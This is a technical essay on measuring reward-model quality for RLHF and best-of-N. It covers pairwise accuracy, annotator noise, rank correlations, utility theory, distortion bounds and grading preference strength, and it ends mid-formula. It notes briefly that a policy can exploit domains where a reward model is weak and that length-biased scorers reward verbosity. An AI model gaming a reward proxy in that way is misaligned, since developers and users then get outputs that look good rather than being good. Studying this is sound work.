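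With language models, developers seldom know the true difference, but they can control where the responses come from. A benchmark that pairs a good answer with a deliberately damaged one may test for mistakes that no real system makes. Frick and colleagues therefore sampled their 32 responses per prompt from a single language model, as best-of-N would. They also discarded most prompts for which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. Ma and colleagues made their pairs hard by using two responses of high general quality, only one of which meets the particular user's requirements. The best model they tested got no more than 76% of these pairs right in any subject area.

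A shortcut that works on most pairs can also produce a respectable score. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, whose results show a strong preference for longer responses. It agreed with 59.8% of the human votes, a higher rate than five of the trained reward models achieved. But it agreed with only 6.1% of votes on pairs where people preferred the shorter response, and it scored 46% on pairs with one correct and one incorrect response, slightly worse than guessing. A developer who reports only the overall figure could mistake a preference for length for an ability to judge quality. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs won by the longer response and pairs won by the shorter one would reveal the problem.

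The most relevant pairs are those the reward model will compare in use. For best-of-N, these are pairs of responses from the language model being sampled, particularly the good responses, since the choice is usually among them. During training, the relevant responses change as the policy changes, so accuracy measured beforehand may not hold halfway through. The developer can sample and label new responses at intervals. A separate fixed set that includes rare but serious errors is also useful, because a sample from a good policy will contain few of them.

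### Disagreement among annotators

Even a perfect reward model will disagree with some labels if the labels are unreliable. Let a be the share of pairs that the reward model orders as intended, and q the share of labels that match the intended preferences. If the reward model's mistakes are unrelated to the labellers' mistakes, then

expected accuracy = a · q + (1 − a) · (1 − q).

The reward model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong. With q at 75%, a perfect reward model agrees with 75% of labels, one that orders 90% of pairs correctly agrees with 70%, and one that orders 80% correctly agrees with 65%. Noisy labels therefore lower every score and shrink the differences between reward models, here by half.

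In Frick and colleagues' data, the best reward model agreed with 66.6% of the votes, and the best combination of language-model judges with 68.6%. Each pair has only one vote, so we can't tell how much of the remaining third is due to the judges and how much to the voters. A developer can estimate the highest agreement a judge could reach by collecting several labels for some of the pairs. If each label is right 75% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three labels is right 84% of the time. But people may also disagree because they want different things. In that case, more votes give a better estimate of what the majority prefers, though the minority will still disagree.

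Measured accuracy can also overstate how well the reward model matches the intended preferences, and can even exceed the ceiling in the formula, if the model shares the annotators' mistakes. For example, if both favour long answers regardless of quality, they agree even when both are wrong. High agreement with the labels shows a good match with the intended preferences only to the extent that the labels match those preferences.

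Missing information can also lower the score. Ma and colleagues usually give the reward models only the prompt and the response, although the right choice depends on the individual user. They attribute the above-chance results to overlap between what that user wants and what people generally want. Adding the user's past questions directly to the input made the reward models less accurate, but accuracy improved when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely requirements.

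### Reporting uncertainty

For n independent pairs, an approximate 95% interval around a measured accuracy a is

a ± 1.96 · √(a(1 − a) / n).

For an accuracy of 70% on 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is plus or minus 2.8 percentage points. Ma and colleagues use Wilson intervals, a variant that works better near 0% and 100%, and get margins of 2.7 to 3.6 points from samples of 767 to 1,074 pairs per subject area. Their weakest reward model got 48.6% on questions about art and entertainment, with an interval from 45.0% to 52.1%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

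The formula overstates the precision when several pairs come from the same prompt. Four responses give six pairs, and a badly wrong score for one response can put up to three of those pairs in the wrong order. The developer can account for this by repeatedly resampling whole prompts with replacement and measuring how much the accuracy varies.

When two reward models are tested on the same pairs, comparing them on the pairs where they differ is better than checking whether the intervals around their accuracies overlap. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, only the first model is right on 60 and only the second is right on 30, and their overall accuracies are 72% and 69%. The intervals overlap, but chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about twice in a thousand times.

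A reward model's rankings can also vary with the wording of a prompt. Zhou and Li write each request in three ways and count how often the reward model ranks the four responses identically under all three. This measure needs no human labels because it compares the reward model only with itself. But a reward model can be perfectly consistent and wrong every time, so consistency can supplement accuracy, not replace it.

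### Ranking responses and ranking language models

Researchers also use reward models to rank whole language models, but a high rank correlation on that task is weak evidence that a reward model judges individual responses accurately. Frick and colleagues had each reward model choose between answers from 20 language models, ranked the language models by how often they won, and compared the result with the ranking from human votes. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of any reward model in the study on individual votes (56.6%), but its ranking of the language models had the highest Spearman's rho with the human ranking (0.95).

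Averaging explains how both can be true. Each language model appears in about 1,600 of the comparisons. If a reward model's mistakes affect all language models equally, they pull every win rate towards 50% but do not change the order. Mistakes that favour some language models over others do not average out. NaiveVerbosityModel had a higher accuracy, 59.8%, but a rho of only 0.34, because its preference for length consistently helps the language models that write the most.

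Best-of-N and training both rely on judgements of individual responses to one prompt, without such averaging. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a summary of the same work by Frick, Li and colleagues, suggests that accuracy may suit training and Spearman's rho may suit evaluating language models. A developer who reads that a reward model has a rank correlation of 0.95 with human preferences should check what the researchers ranked.

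### What the scores predict after training and selection

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) noted that developers commonly computed accuracy on a fixed set of preferences, although it was still unclear whether this predicted performance. Frick and colleagues tested it in the same year with nine popular reward models. They drew 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each reward model, they built a dataset by labeling its highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and a response from a randomly chosen rank as rejected. They then trained a copy of the language model on each dataset with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the trained models with one another and with three untrained ones, casting 12,190 votes over six days.

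They found that accuracy on human votes best predicted how people rated the trained models, while the correlations for rankings of whole language models were close to zero. The table gives Pearson correlations calculated from the published scores of the nine reward models.

| Measure of the reward model | What it judges | Correlation with human rating after training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on human votes | Individual responses | 0.71 |
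| Accuracy on correct and incorrect responses | Individual responses | 0.60 |
| Agreement on win rates | Pairs of language models | 0.33 |
| Kendall's tau | Ranking of 20 language models | 0.06 |
| Spearman's rho | Ranking of 20 language models | −0.05 |

Although Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had a rho of 0.95, people rated the language model trained with it at 1,173 points, about the same as the untrained version's 1,178. The highest rating was 1,216, for the language model trained with Athene-RM-70B, the most accurate of the nine reward models.

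Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark as a whole. The correlation for accuracy reached 0.80 when they scored each reward model mainly on its weakest categories of prompt. They suggest that a language model can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. This is plausible, but they compared many measures and categories on only nine reward models, and the best of many correlations tends to be high partly by chance. Even the correlation of 0.71 for overall accuracy has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. That correlation would be 0.28 without the two Athene reward models, which had the highest accuracies and the best results.

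The experiment's design also favoured ordinal measures. The training data recorded only which of two responses a reward model ranked higher, so doubling or cubing its scores would not have changed the data. The results therefore can't show whether accuracy still predicts success when training uses the scores themselves.

Malik and colleagues tested both kinds of use with larger samples. For selection, they drew 16 responses to each prompt from one language model and used each of 113 reward models to select among them. The tasks included mathematics, programming, factual questions and following instructions. A reward model's average score on *RewardBench 2* had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the responses it selected. This is much stronger evidence than a sample of nine reward models, although the researchers had trained many of the 113 themselves as variants, so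 they are not fully independent. The result also fits the theory of best-of-N, and the benchmark is close to a best-of-4 test.

They trained language models with 17 reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that uses the reward models' scores directly. The benchmark identified poor reward models, but among those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on it, a higher score brought little improvement. The trained language models all performed about as well as a comparable one trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3 across nine tasks. The language model averaged 54.1 before training.

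Some reward models with top benchmark scores did much worse than this. The largest drops came when the reward model and the policy were built from different versions of the underlying language model. Results also suffered when the reward model had learned from different prompts than the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to adapt the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own system instead of using the finished model as it is. They describe accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good training.

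The experiment didn't test whether cardinal error caused the weaker result in training. It could have, since PPO depends on the gaps between scores and best-of-N doesn't. But the mismatched reward models may instead have ordered the policy's own responses badly, which a better choice of pairs would have exposed. Malik and colleagues also cite Razin and colleagues' finding that training is affected by the variance of a reward model's scores, which accuracy doesn't measure.

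*Personalized RewardBench* offers less evidence than its conclusions suggest. Ma and colleagues ranked reward models by their accuracy on the benchmark and compared this with their ranking by results in use. Spearman's rho between the two rankings was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier personalised benchmarks. They conclude that their benchmark is a faithful predictor. But each correlation was calculated from only six reward models, and unrelated rankings of six models would produce a rho of at least 0.26 by chance about a third of the time and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

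Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by pointing to the narrow intervals around each reward model's accuracy. Those intervals show that about 1,000 pairs are enough to measure one reward model's accuracy, but the study tested the relation between accuracy and results on only six reward models, so the intervals don't show that it would hold for others. Other measures in the study, which give more weight to the top of the ranking, also favour the new benchmark, but they use the same six reward models. The trained policy was very small, with half a billion parameters, and another language model judged its responses.

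### The case for accuracy

A developer can compute accuracy without knowing the intended utility of any response. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* gives this as a main reason for accuracy's popularity, since annotators can supply the labels it needs. Measures that compare two objectives numerically need a ground truth, or a substitute such as human ratings of magnitude, and these are harder to collect and trust.

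Accuracy also takes little work to measure once the labels exist, because testing another reward model only requires scoring the same responses. The alternative is to train a language model with each candidate and have people judge the results. Frick and colleagues call this the ultimate test of a reward model, but they ran it on only nine because of the cost. A developer can compute accuracy on every version of a reward model, for every category of prompt, and reserve full training runs for the few that do well.

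Accuracy measures the right property for best-of-N with a fixed number of draws, provided that the pairs come from the language model in use and include enough of its best responses. Top-1 accuracy among several candidates is closest to the task itself. For training that uses the scores, the evidence from *RewardBench 2* supports rejecting a reward model with low accuracy, but gives little reason to choose between models with decent accuracy because of a difference of a few points.

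## Finding the trade-offs that an ordering leaves open

A developer usually has to choose between policies, and one may do better than another in some cases and worse in others. Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on their sizes, so even a complete and correct ordering of outcomes can leave the choice open. This happens when a system takes risks, when it answers many different prompts, and when it serves people who disagree.

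### A gamble between the best and the worst answer

Suppose the system can reply to the medical question in two ways. It can give the terse answer B, which it is certain to get right, or attempt a full answer, which comes out as A with probability p and otherwise as the dangerous answer D. The ordering puts A above B and B above D, but this doesn't determine which way the system should reply.

The attempt has an average intended utility of 10p − 90(1 − p), or 100p − 90, and B has 9. The attempt is therefore better only if p is above 0.99. By the learned scores, the attempt averages 10p and B scores 5, so the attempt looks better whenever p is above 0.5. For any p between 0.5 and 0.99, a system that follows the learned scores chooses the attempt when it should choose B, and loses an average of 99 − 100p in intended utility.

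| Probability p of A | Average learned score of the attempt (B scores 5) | Average intended utility of the attempt (B has 9) | Regret from following the learned scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | −50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 6 | −30 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.98 | 9.8 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.995 | 9.95 | 9.5 | 0 |

The two thresholds, 0.99 and 0.5, are B's positions on the earlier scale from 0 (D) to 1 (A). Cubing the learned scores would move the threshold from 0.5 to 0.125. Any threshold between 0 and 1 is compatible with the order A, B, D.

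An ordering settles some choices between gambles. A policy that gives A 60% of the time, B 35% and D 5% is better than one that gives them 50%, 40% and 10%, whatever the gaps in utility between them, because it has a higher chance of A and a higher chance of B or better. Statisticians call this relation stochastic dominance. This is why training with a KL penalty on correctly ordered scores cannot lower average intended utility below the reference policy's. The attempt at a full answer doesn't dominate B, because it has a higher chance of A but a lower chance of B or better.

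### How preferences between gambles fix magnitudes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's derivation of magnitudes from preferences among gambles rests on four axioms, which Whitfill and Slocum also use:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- Continuity: if x is better than y and y is better than z, some mixture of x and z is exactly as good as y.
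- Independence: if x is better than y, then a chance α of x and otherwise z is better than the same chance of y and otherwise z, for any z and any α above 0.

A person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function u exists such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average u. The preferences fix u up to a positive affine transformation.

To construct utilities for the medical question, we can assign 0 to D and 1 to A. By continuity, there is a probability q at which the person is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability q and D otherwise. The gamble has an average utility of q, so B also has a utility of q. For the intended preferences, q is 0.99. If we had assigned −90 to D and 10 to A instead, B's utility would be −90 + 0.99 × 100 = 9. The two assigned numbers set the zero point and the unit, and the person's preferences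 determine the other utilities.

Independence extends this to gambles with any number of outcomes, because it lets the person replace B in any larger gamble with the equivalent gamble between A and D. Repeating this step turns every gamble into one between A and D alone, and the better gamble is the one with the higher chance of A.

The person in this construction only has to say which of two options is better, not by how much. An ordering of all gambles therefore contains the magnitudes, which are missing only from an ordering of outcomes. In principle, seven yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining range, would place B on the scale to within one percentage point. Even that is coarse near the top of the scale, where the gap between B and D is 99 times the gap between A and B if B is at 0.99, but 49 times if B is at 0.98 and 199 times if B is at 0.995.

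Pairwise accuracy can also reveal the error if the pairs include gambles. If p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the learned scores would rank B and the attempt wrongly 49% of the time, even though they order all three outcomes correctly.

### The objection to independence

The best-known objection to expected utility comes from a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In a common version, the first choice is between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second.

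No utility function fits both answers. Taking the certain million implies that

0.11 · u(1 million) > 0.10 · u(5 million) + 0.01 · u(nothing),

and the second answer implies the reverse. The two choices differ only in the remaining 89% of cases, which bring a million in the first and nothing in the second, whichever option the person takes. Independence requires the person to ignore those cases.

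Defenders of the axiom consider the common pattern a mistake. If the person first learns that the 89% event has not happened, the remaining decision is the same in both problems, so it is hard to see why that event should change it. Critics reply that certainty has a value of its own, and that getting nothing is worse for someone who turned down a sure million. One can save the axiom by counting that disappointment as part of the outcome. But then the utility of an outcome depends on what else was on offer, and a utility measured in one choice may not carry over to another.

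If the intended preferences violate independence, no single set of numbers like 10, 9 and −90 can represent them across all gambles. The ordering of outcomes would still not be enough. Rank-dependent utility, a leading alternative theory, also depends on the magnitudes of utilities, and it adds a function w that converts probabilities into decision weights. The attempt at a full answer would then be better than B if w(p) exceeded 0.99, so the developer would have to know both the utilities and the weighting function.

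The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* argues that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on context and framing, can be intransitive when the material is complex, and combine several qualities that a reward model reduces to one number. Combining qualities doesn't in itself violate the axioms, since a person can weigh accuracy against brevity and still have complete and transitive preferences. The other problems make it harder to recover an intended utility from annotators' comparisons, and if the developer's considered preferences are also unstable, there may be no single utility to recover.

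### Exchanges between prompts

Training that improves a language model's answers to some prompts can worsen its answers to others. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a developer cannot always use comparisons between responses to the same prompt to decide which of these trade-offs to accept.

In this framework, the developer has preferences between language models, and these preferences satisfy the four axioms. Preferences between responses follow from them. One response to a prompt is better than another if switching to it, with all other behaviour unchanged, would improve every language model. The dataset contains any number of comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. A training algorithm takes this dataset and a set of feasible language models, and returns one of those models. A model is feasible if the network can represent it and it is close enough to the pretrained model.

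The theorem states that no such algorithm returns the developer's most preferred feasible model for every possible preference and every feasible set.

The proof needs only two language models and two prompts. One prompt is the medical question, and the other asks for a limerick. A good limerick has an intended utility of 0.10 and a poor one −0.90. The first model answers B and writes a poor limerick, while the second answers D and writes a good one. Another developer, who runs a site for comic verse, might multiply all the limerick utilities by 200.

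| | Answer B and a poor limerick | Answer D and a good limerick |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | 9 − 0.9 = 8.1 | −90 + 0.1 = −89.9 |
| Comic-verse developer | 9 − 180 = −171 | −90 + 20 = −70 |

The original developer wants the first language model and the comic-verse developer wants the second. But both prefer B to D, and both prefer the good limerick to the poor one, so they supply identical comparisons. Given those comparisons and the same two candidates, a deterministic algorithm will make the same choice for both developers and be wrong for one of them. Choosing at random would be right at most half the time for at least one of them. The second developer's priorities are odd, but comparisons within a prompt can't rule them out, however many are collected.

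The result depends on the feasible set forcing a trade-off. If a developer could have both answer B and the good limerick, the ordering within each prompt would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that training involves such trade-offs. They tracked the loss on 100 validation comparisons while training a language model with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. This fits their account, but some of the increases may come from poor generalisation, because the model did not train on the validation comparisons.

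The theorem also assumes that every label matches the developer's preference. The Bradley-Terry model instead estimates the size of the gap between two responses from how often people choose each one, which gives an algorithm more information than the theorem allows. Whitfill and Slocum reply that real datasets typically contain only one comparison per pair, so the data don't show how often people would choose each response. A reward model can estimate that frequency from similar pairs, but even an exact frequency would measure how consistently people prefer one response, not how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay for the better response.

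### One unit for all prompts

Whitfill and Slocum also work out how much freedom remains in the scores once the developer's preferences between language models are known. They first show that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a score r(x, y) for each prompt x and response y such that the developer always prefers the policy with the higher value of

V(π) = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y), summed over all prompts and responses.

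The proof treats the prompt as a chance event. A language model is then like a bet in which each prompt leads to a different gamble over responses, and the formula comes from an existing theorem about such bets. The score has to depend on the prompt as well as the response, because the same words can be right for one prompt and useless for another. For example, the terse "no" correctly answers the medical question but fails as a response to the request for a limerick.

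Two sets of scores represent the same preferences exactly when

r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + b(x), with a greater than 0.

The constant b can differ from prompt to prompt, but the multiplier a has to be the same for all of them. If V and V′ rank all policies the same way, then V′ must be an increasing function of V. Both are averages, so mixing two policies in any proportion mixes their values in the same proportion, and the only increasing functions that preserve this are straight lines. Hence V′ equals a · V plus a constant for every policy. This equation must still hold when a policy's responses to only one prompt change, so r′ − a · r must be the same for every response to that prompt.

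These are the changes that don't affect the result of KL-penalised training when the developer rescales λ. They don't include a separate multiplier for each prompt, which is the only difference between the two developers in the example. Both developers have the same ratios between gaps within the medical question and within the limerick request. A reward model could therefore reproduce every such ratio and still give a higher score to the language model that gives the dangerous answer. A check that rescales the scores separately for each prompt would miss this error.

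The formula for V has no separate term for how often users send each prompt, so r has to include it. If 200 users ask for a limerick for every one who asks the medical question, under the original intended utilities the better limericks add 200 units, which outweighs the 99 lost on the dangerous answer. If a developer finds that conclusion unacceptable, that is evidence that those utilities misstate the intended preferences.

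Independence is also a substantial assumption, because it makes the values of different prompts add up. Suppose two users ask the same question, one in English and the other in Swahili, and a developer considers failing either user equally bad. One language model always answers correctly in English and never in Swahili. Another does the reverse, and a third answers correctly half the time in each language. On each prompt, the third model behaves like an equal mixture of the first two, so independence implies that a developer who is indifferent between the first two must find the third no better. But someone who cares about treating the two users alike may well prefer the third, and no score summed over prompts can express that preference.

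### Why votes can hide what people would gain

Whitfill and Slocum consider the preferences of a single developer. When a reward model learns from many users who want different things, its scores also have to settle conflicts between them. A common aim is to maximise average utility across users, which requires knowing how much each one gains or loses.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains why votes don't reveal which response has the higher average utility, even when there are only two responses. If users choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, the share who vote for one response is the average of a logistic function of each user's utility gap between the two. The logistic function flattens out, so a gap ten times as large doesn't shift the probability of a person's vote ten times as much. Two populations can therefore produce the same vote shares but differ in which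 response has the higher average utility.

For example, suppose one version of answer A warns about a third medicine. About 19% of users take that medicine, and for them the version with the warning is worth 1 and any version without it is worth 0. The other 81% find the warning a slight nuisance, so for them the version with it is worth 0 and any other is worth 0.1. Suppose also that users vote for the version that is better for them 99% of the time when the two versions differ in worth by 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they then do so 61% of the time when the difference is 0.1. The vote splits evenly because the minority's stronger preferences offset the majority's greater numbers, but the average utility is 0.187 with the warning and 0.081 without it.

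If one version contains the warning and 99 don't, voters split evenly between every pair of versions. A method that uses only the votes can do no better than guess, so it will almost always pick a version without the warning. The best available average utility is then about 2.3 times what the method achieves.

### Distortion and its lower bound

Distortion measures this kind of loss. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A method with a distortion of 1 always finds the best policy, while one with a distortion of 3 can end up with a third of the best average utility. Gölz and colleagues take the measure from social choice theory, which studies how to combine the preferences of many people. In their model, every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers response x to response y with probability σ(β · (u(x)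 − u(y))). The parameter β, which they call the Bradley-Terry temperature, sets how consistently users choose.

If each user supplies one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many responses. For large β, this is about half of β. The bound holds even with unlimited data, and its proof uses a population like the one in the warning example, with the weak preferences made as small as possible. The formula is the ratio between two slopes of the logistic function: its slope at zero, which is 1/4, and its average slope between zero and β, which is (σ(β) − 1/2) / β. The first determines how much a very small gap counts in the vote for each unit of utility, and the second does the same for the largest possible gap.

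Without a KL constraint, RLHF also has an upper limit, equal to the square of this formula. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a response beats another drawn at random from the comparison data. It does so because the best fit makes each response's predicted win rate equal its observed win rate, and a higher fitted score means a higher predicted win rate. Unconstrained training puts all the probability on the response with the highest Borda score.

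| β | Chance that a user picks a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

More consistent users make the problem worse. When β is low, the logistic function is almost straight over the range of gaps, so vote shares are nearly proportional to average gaps in utility. When β is high, a user with a moderate preference votes almost as predictably as one with an extreme preference, so the votes carry less information about the strength of preferences.

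### The exponential bound for RLHF

The proof that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially under a KL constraint uses three responses, here called X, Y and Z. A large majority of users assign a utility of 1 to Z, 1/β to X and 0 to Y. A tiny minority assign 1 to Y and 0 to the others. Z appears in almost all the comparisons, but it is so rare under the reference policy that the constraint prevents training from using it much. X and Y each have a probability of about half under the reference policy, and the constraint is just loose enough to let training move nearly all the probability to either one.

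X is much better than Y on average. But the reward model learns about them mainly from how often each beats Z, and both nearly always lose. The majority votes for X over Z only slightly more often than for Y over Z, whereas the minority reliably votes for Y over Z. A minority of the right size can therefore make Y beat Z more often than X does, which gives Y the higher score. Direct comparisons between X and Y would favour X, but they are too rare to correct the fit. Training then moves the policy to Y.

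With β at 4.6, a minority of 5% is enough if Z is 100 times as common in the comparisons as X or Y. The average utility is about 0.21 for X and 0.05 for Y, so RLHF gets less than a quarter of the average utility it could. With β at 10, a minority of 0.03% is enough if Z is 22,000 times as common, and the average utility of X is then about 330 times that of Y.

This failure belongs to the method, because another one avoids it with the same comparisons. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) doesn't give each response a score. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the votes, on average, against those of any other policy within the KL constraint. One of those other policies is the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that for any two policies π and π′,

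share of votes for π − 1/2 ≤ β · (L · U(π) − ℓ · U(π′)),

where U is average utility, L is the logistic function's slope at zero and ℓ is its average slope up to β. If π is the NLHF policy and π′ the best one, the left side is at least zero, so U(π′) / U(π) is at most L / ℓ. That is exactly the lower bound for all methods. NLHF therefore has the best possible guarantee, with or without a KL constraint.

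### The reply on mismatched distributions

In the exponential example, the responses in the comparisons are very different from those the reference policy gives. Gölz and colleagues acknowledged that their proof relies on this difference, and left open how RLHF performs when the two sets of responses match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answers that question for RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps the learned scores within a fixed range. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so the second refines the first more than it opposes it.

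Oko and colleagues conclude that the exponential growth is caused by the mismatch and is not inherent in RLHF. In what they call a representative regime of the KL penalty, the distortion is proportional to β · B, up to logarithmic factors. B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. When the two distributions are identical, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, which matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor.

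B is a logarithm, so it rises slowly. A response that is ten times as common in one distribution as in the other contributes 2.3, and one that is 100 times as common contributes 4.6. This fits the plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The example with X, Y and Z has an extreme mismatch by design, since Z dominates the comparisons and hardly ever occurs under the reference policy.

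The result supports collecting comparisons between responses from the language model the developer is about to train, since using a finished reward model from elsewhere creates a mismatch. Malik and colleagues' poorest results in training also came from reward models built on a different version of the underlying language model, although their experiment didn't separate disagreement between users from other causes. The reply covers only clipped rewards, and a developer can't tell from a bound "up to a constant" whether the loss is 10% or two-thirds.

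Matching the distributions of single responses may also be insufficient if the pairs are chosen selectively. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can be unbounded for any β when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. They point out that Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models with the same kind of fit, shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### What the bounds imply for typical populations

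Lower bounds on distortion come from populations constructed to make a method perform badly, so they limit what anyone can guarantee but don't show how often such losses occur. Upper bounds are more useful to a developer because they hold for every population that fits the assumptions, including typical ones. When β is 4.6, an NLHF policy achieves at least 43% of the best achievable average utility, and possibly much closer to 100%.

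How close depends on whether the people on the losing side of a vote care more than those on the winning side. If all users had the same utilities, enough comparisons would recover them and nothing would be lost. With two responses, there is also no loss if everyone prefers their choice by the same margin, because the majority's choice then has the higher average utility. The risk is greatest on questions where a few people have much more at stake than the rest, as with the warning about a third medicine. Neither paper measures how common such questions are, which would require data on how strong people's preferences are.

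The ratio also depends on where zero utility is set. In the warning example, the two averages are 0.187 and 0.081, a ratio of 2.3. Adding 1 to every user's utilities changes no one's preferences or votes, but it raises the averages to 1.187 and 1.081 and lowers the ratio to 1.1, while the difference stays at 0.106. Distortion is therefore meaningful only if zero utility has a definite meaning, for instance a response with no value to the user. If there is no natural zero, the difference, which is regret, is the better measure.

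Averaging across people also requires a common unit, which comes from assuming that everyone has the same β. A user who votes 61% to 39% then counts as having a weak preference, but that user might have a strong preference and little patience for the task, and a single vote can't show which.

Even with a common unit, an average is only one way to weigh people's interests. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* compares a response worth 2 to every user with one worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who wants to avoid leaving people badly off would choose the first. One comparison per person can't support that judgement, because an evenly split vote could come from users who are all indifferent or from two camps with strong opposing views.

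Asking each person for two comparisons can reveal the difference. If utilities depend linearly on known features of the responses, and some mild further conditions hold, two comparisons per person are enough to identify how preferences are distributed across the population. But the method has to use the fact that both answers came from the same person. RLHF pools all comparisons as if they came from one user, and Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to it however many comparisons each person provides.

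## Obtaining human judgements of magnitude

To measure cardinal error, a developer needs magnitudes to compare the learned scores with. The magnitudes in the running example are assumed, but for real responses the developer has to get them from people. The developer can infer them from how often people choose each response, ask annotators to grade the strength of their preferences, offer annotators gambles, or ask what they would pay.

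### Inferring gaps from choice frequencies

The cheapest method uses comparisons that the developer already has. If a share p of people choose the better of two responses, the Bradley-Terry model puts the gap between them at

gap = log( p / (1 − p) ).

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that people's choices between pairs of options can reveal the size of preference gaps as well as their direction, under two strict conditions. The data must be unlimited, so that every pair recurs often enough to show the probability of each choice exactly, and people's mistakes must follow the assumed formula. If people made no mistakes, their choices would reveal only the order of the options. The method therefore uses people's inconsistency to measure gaps, and it works badly where they are almost perfectly consistent.

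Suppose people chose between the medical answers according to the intended utilities and the Bradley-Terry formula. A and B differ by 1, so 73% of people would choose A. B and the dangerous answer D differ by 99, so people would choose D about once in 10⁴³ comparisons, and no dataset could distinguish that gap from one of 50. If people were 20 times less consistent, about 0.7% would choose D over B, which is measurable. But only 51.2% would then choose A over B, and it would take about 6,000 comparisons to tell that from an even split. Adding intermediate answers could allow the gap between B and D to be measured in smaller steps, but people would have to compare each neighbouring pair many times.

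Gaps of ordinary size are also hard to estimate when people nearly agree. If 7 people in 1,000 choose D over B, the estimated gap is 5.0, with a 95% interval from about 4.2 to 5.7. With only 100 people, there is an even chance that nobody chooses D, which would make the estimate infinite.

The estimated gaps also depend on the assumed form of the noise. Choice shares of 73% and 99.3% imply that the second gap is 5 times the first under Bradley-Terry, but only 4 times if the noise is normally distributed. A developer with repeated comparisons can test the assumption on sets of three responses, since the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and D should equal the gap between A and D.

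Even data that pass this test may not measure importance. Whitfill and Slocum compare two pairs of responses. In the first pair, the responses differ only in an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone rejects the worse response in both pairs, so Bradley-Terry assigns both pairs the same gap.

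This happens because choice frequencies depend on the size of the gap relative to the noise, and Bradley-Terry assumes the noise is the same for every pair. When two responses differ only by one misspelt word, annotators have nothing else to disagree about, so they choose almost unanimously even though the gap is tiny. More annotators would make the frequencies more precise, but the frequencies would still depend on the noise.

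*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that most real datasets compare each pair only once, so standard training has to learn the strength of preferences entirely by generalising from one comparison to others. Sun and Shen question the model's use here on similar grounds, since its original purpose was to rate players in games of chance and skill. They propose training an ordinary binary classifier instead, which preserves the order of responses but is not meant to measure the gaps between them.

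### Grading the strength of a preference

Annotators can also say how strongly they prefer a response. In the public datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, they grade each comparison on a seven-point scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Developers do not always use such grades. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of the language model Llama 3 collected four grades of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the comparisons with the other two.

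Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three common ways to put grades into the Bradley-Terry loss:

- subtract a margin from the gap, such as 3 for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better", so that stronger preferences need wider gaps
- multiply the loss by a weight, such as 3 for the strongest preferences and 1 for the weakest
- treat the grade as a choice probability, such as 95% for the strongest preference and 65% for the weakest

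Under the third method, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.9 for the strongest grade and 0.6 for the weakest. The ratio between these gaps comes from the percentages the developer chose, not from the annotators, so the developer can't use this method to learn from annotators how much worse a dangerous answer is.

Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the boundaries between grades from data, using a statistical method called ordinal regression. Six thresholds divide the possible score gaps into seven intervals, one for each grade. An annotator usually gives the grade whose interval contains the gap, but noise can push the judgement into another interval. The probability that the grade falls below a threshold ζ is

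σ(ζ − s),

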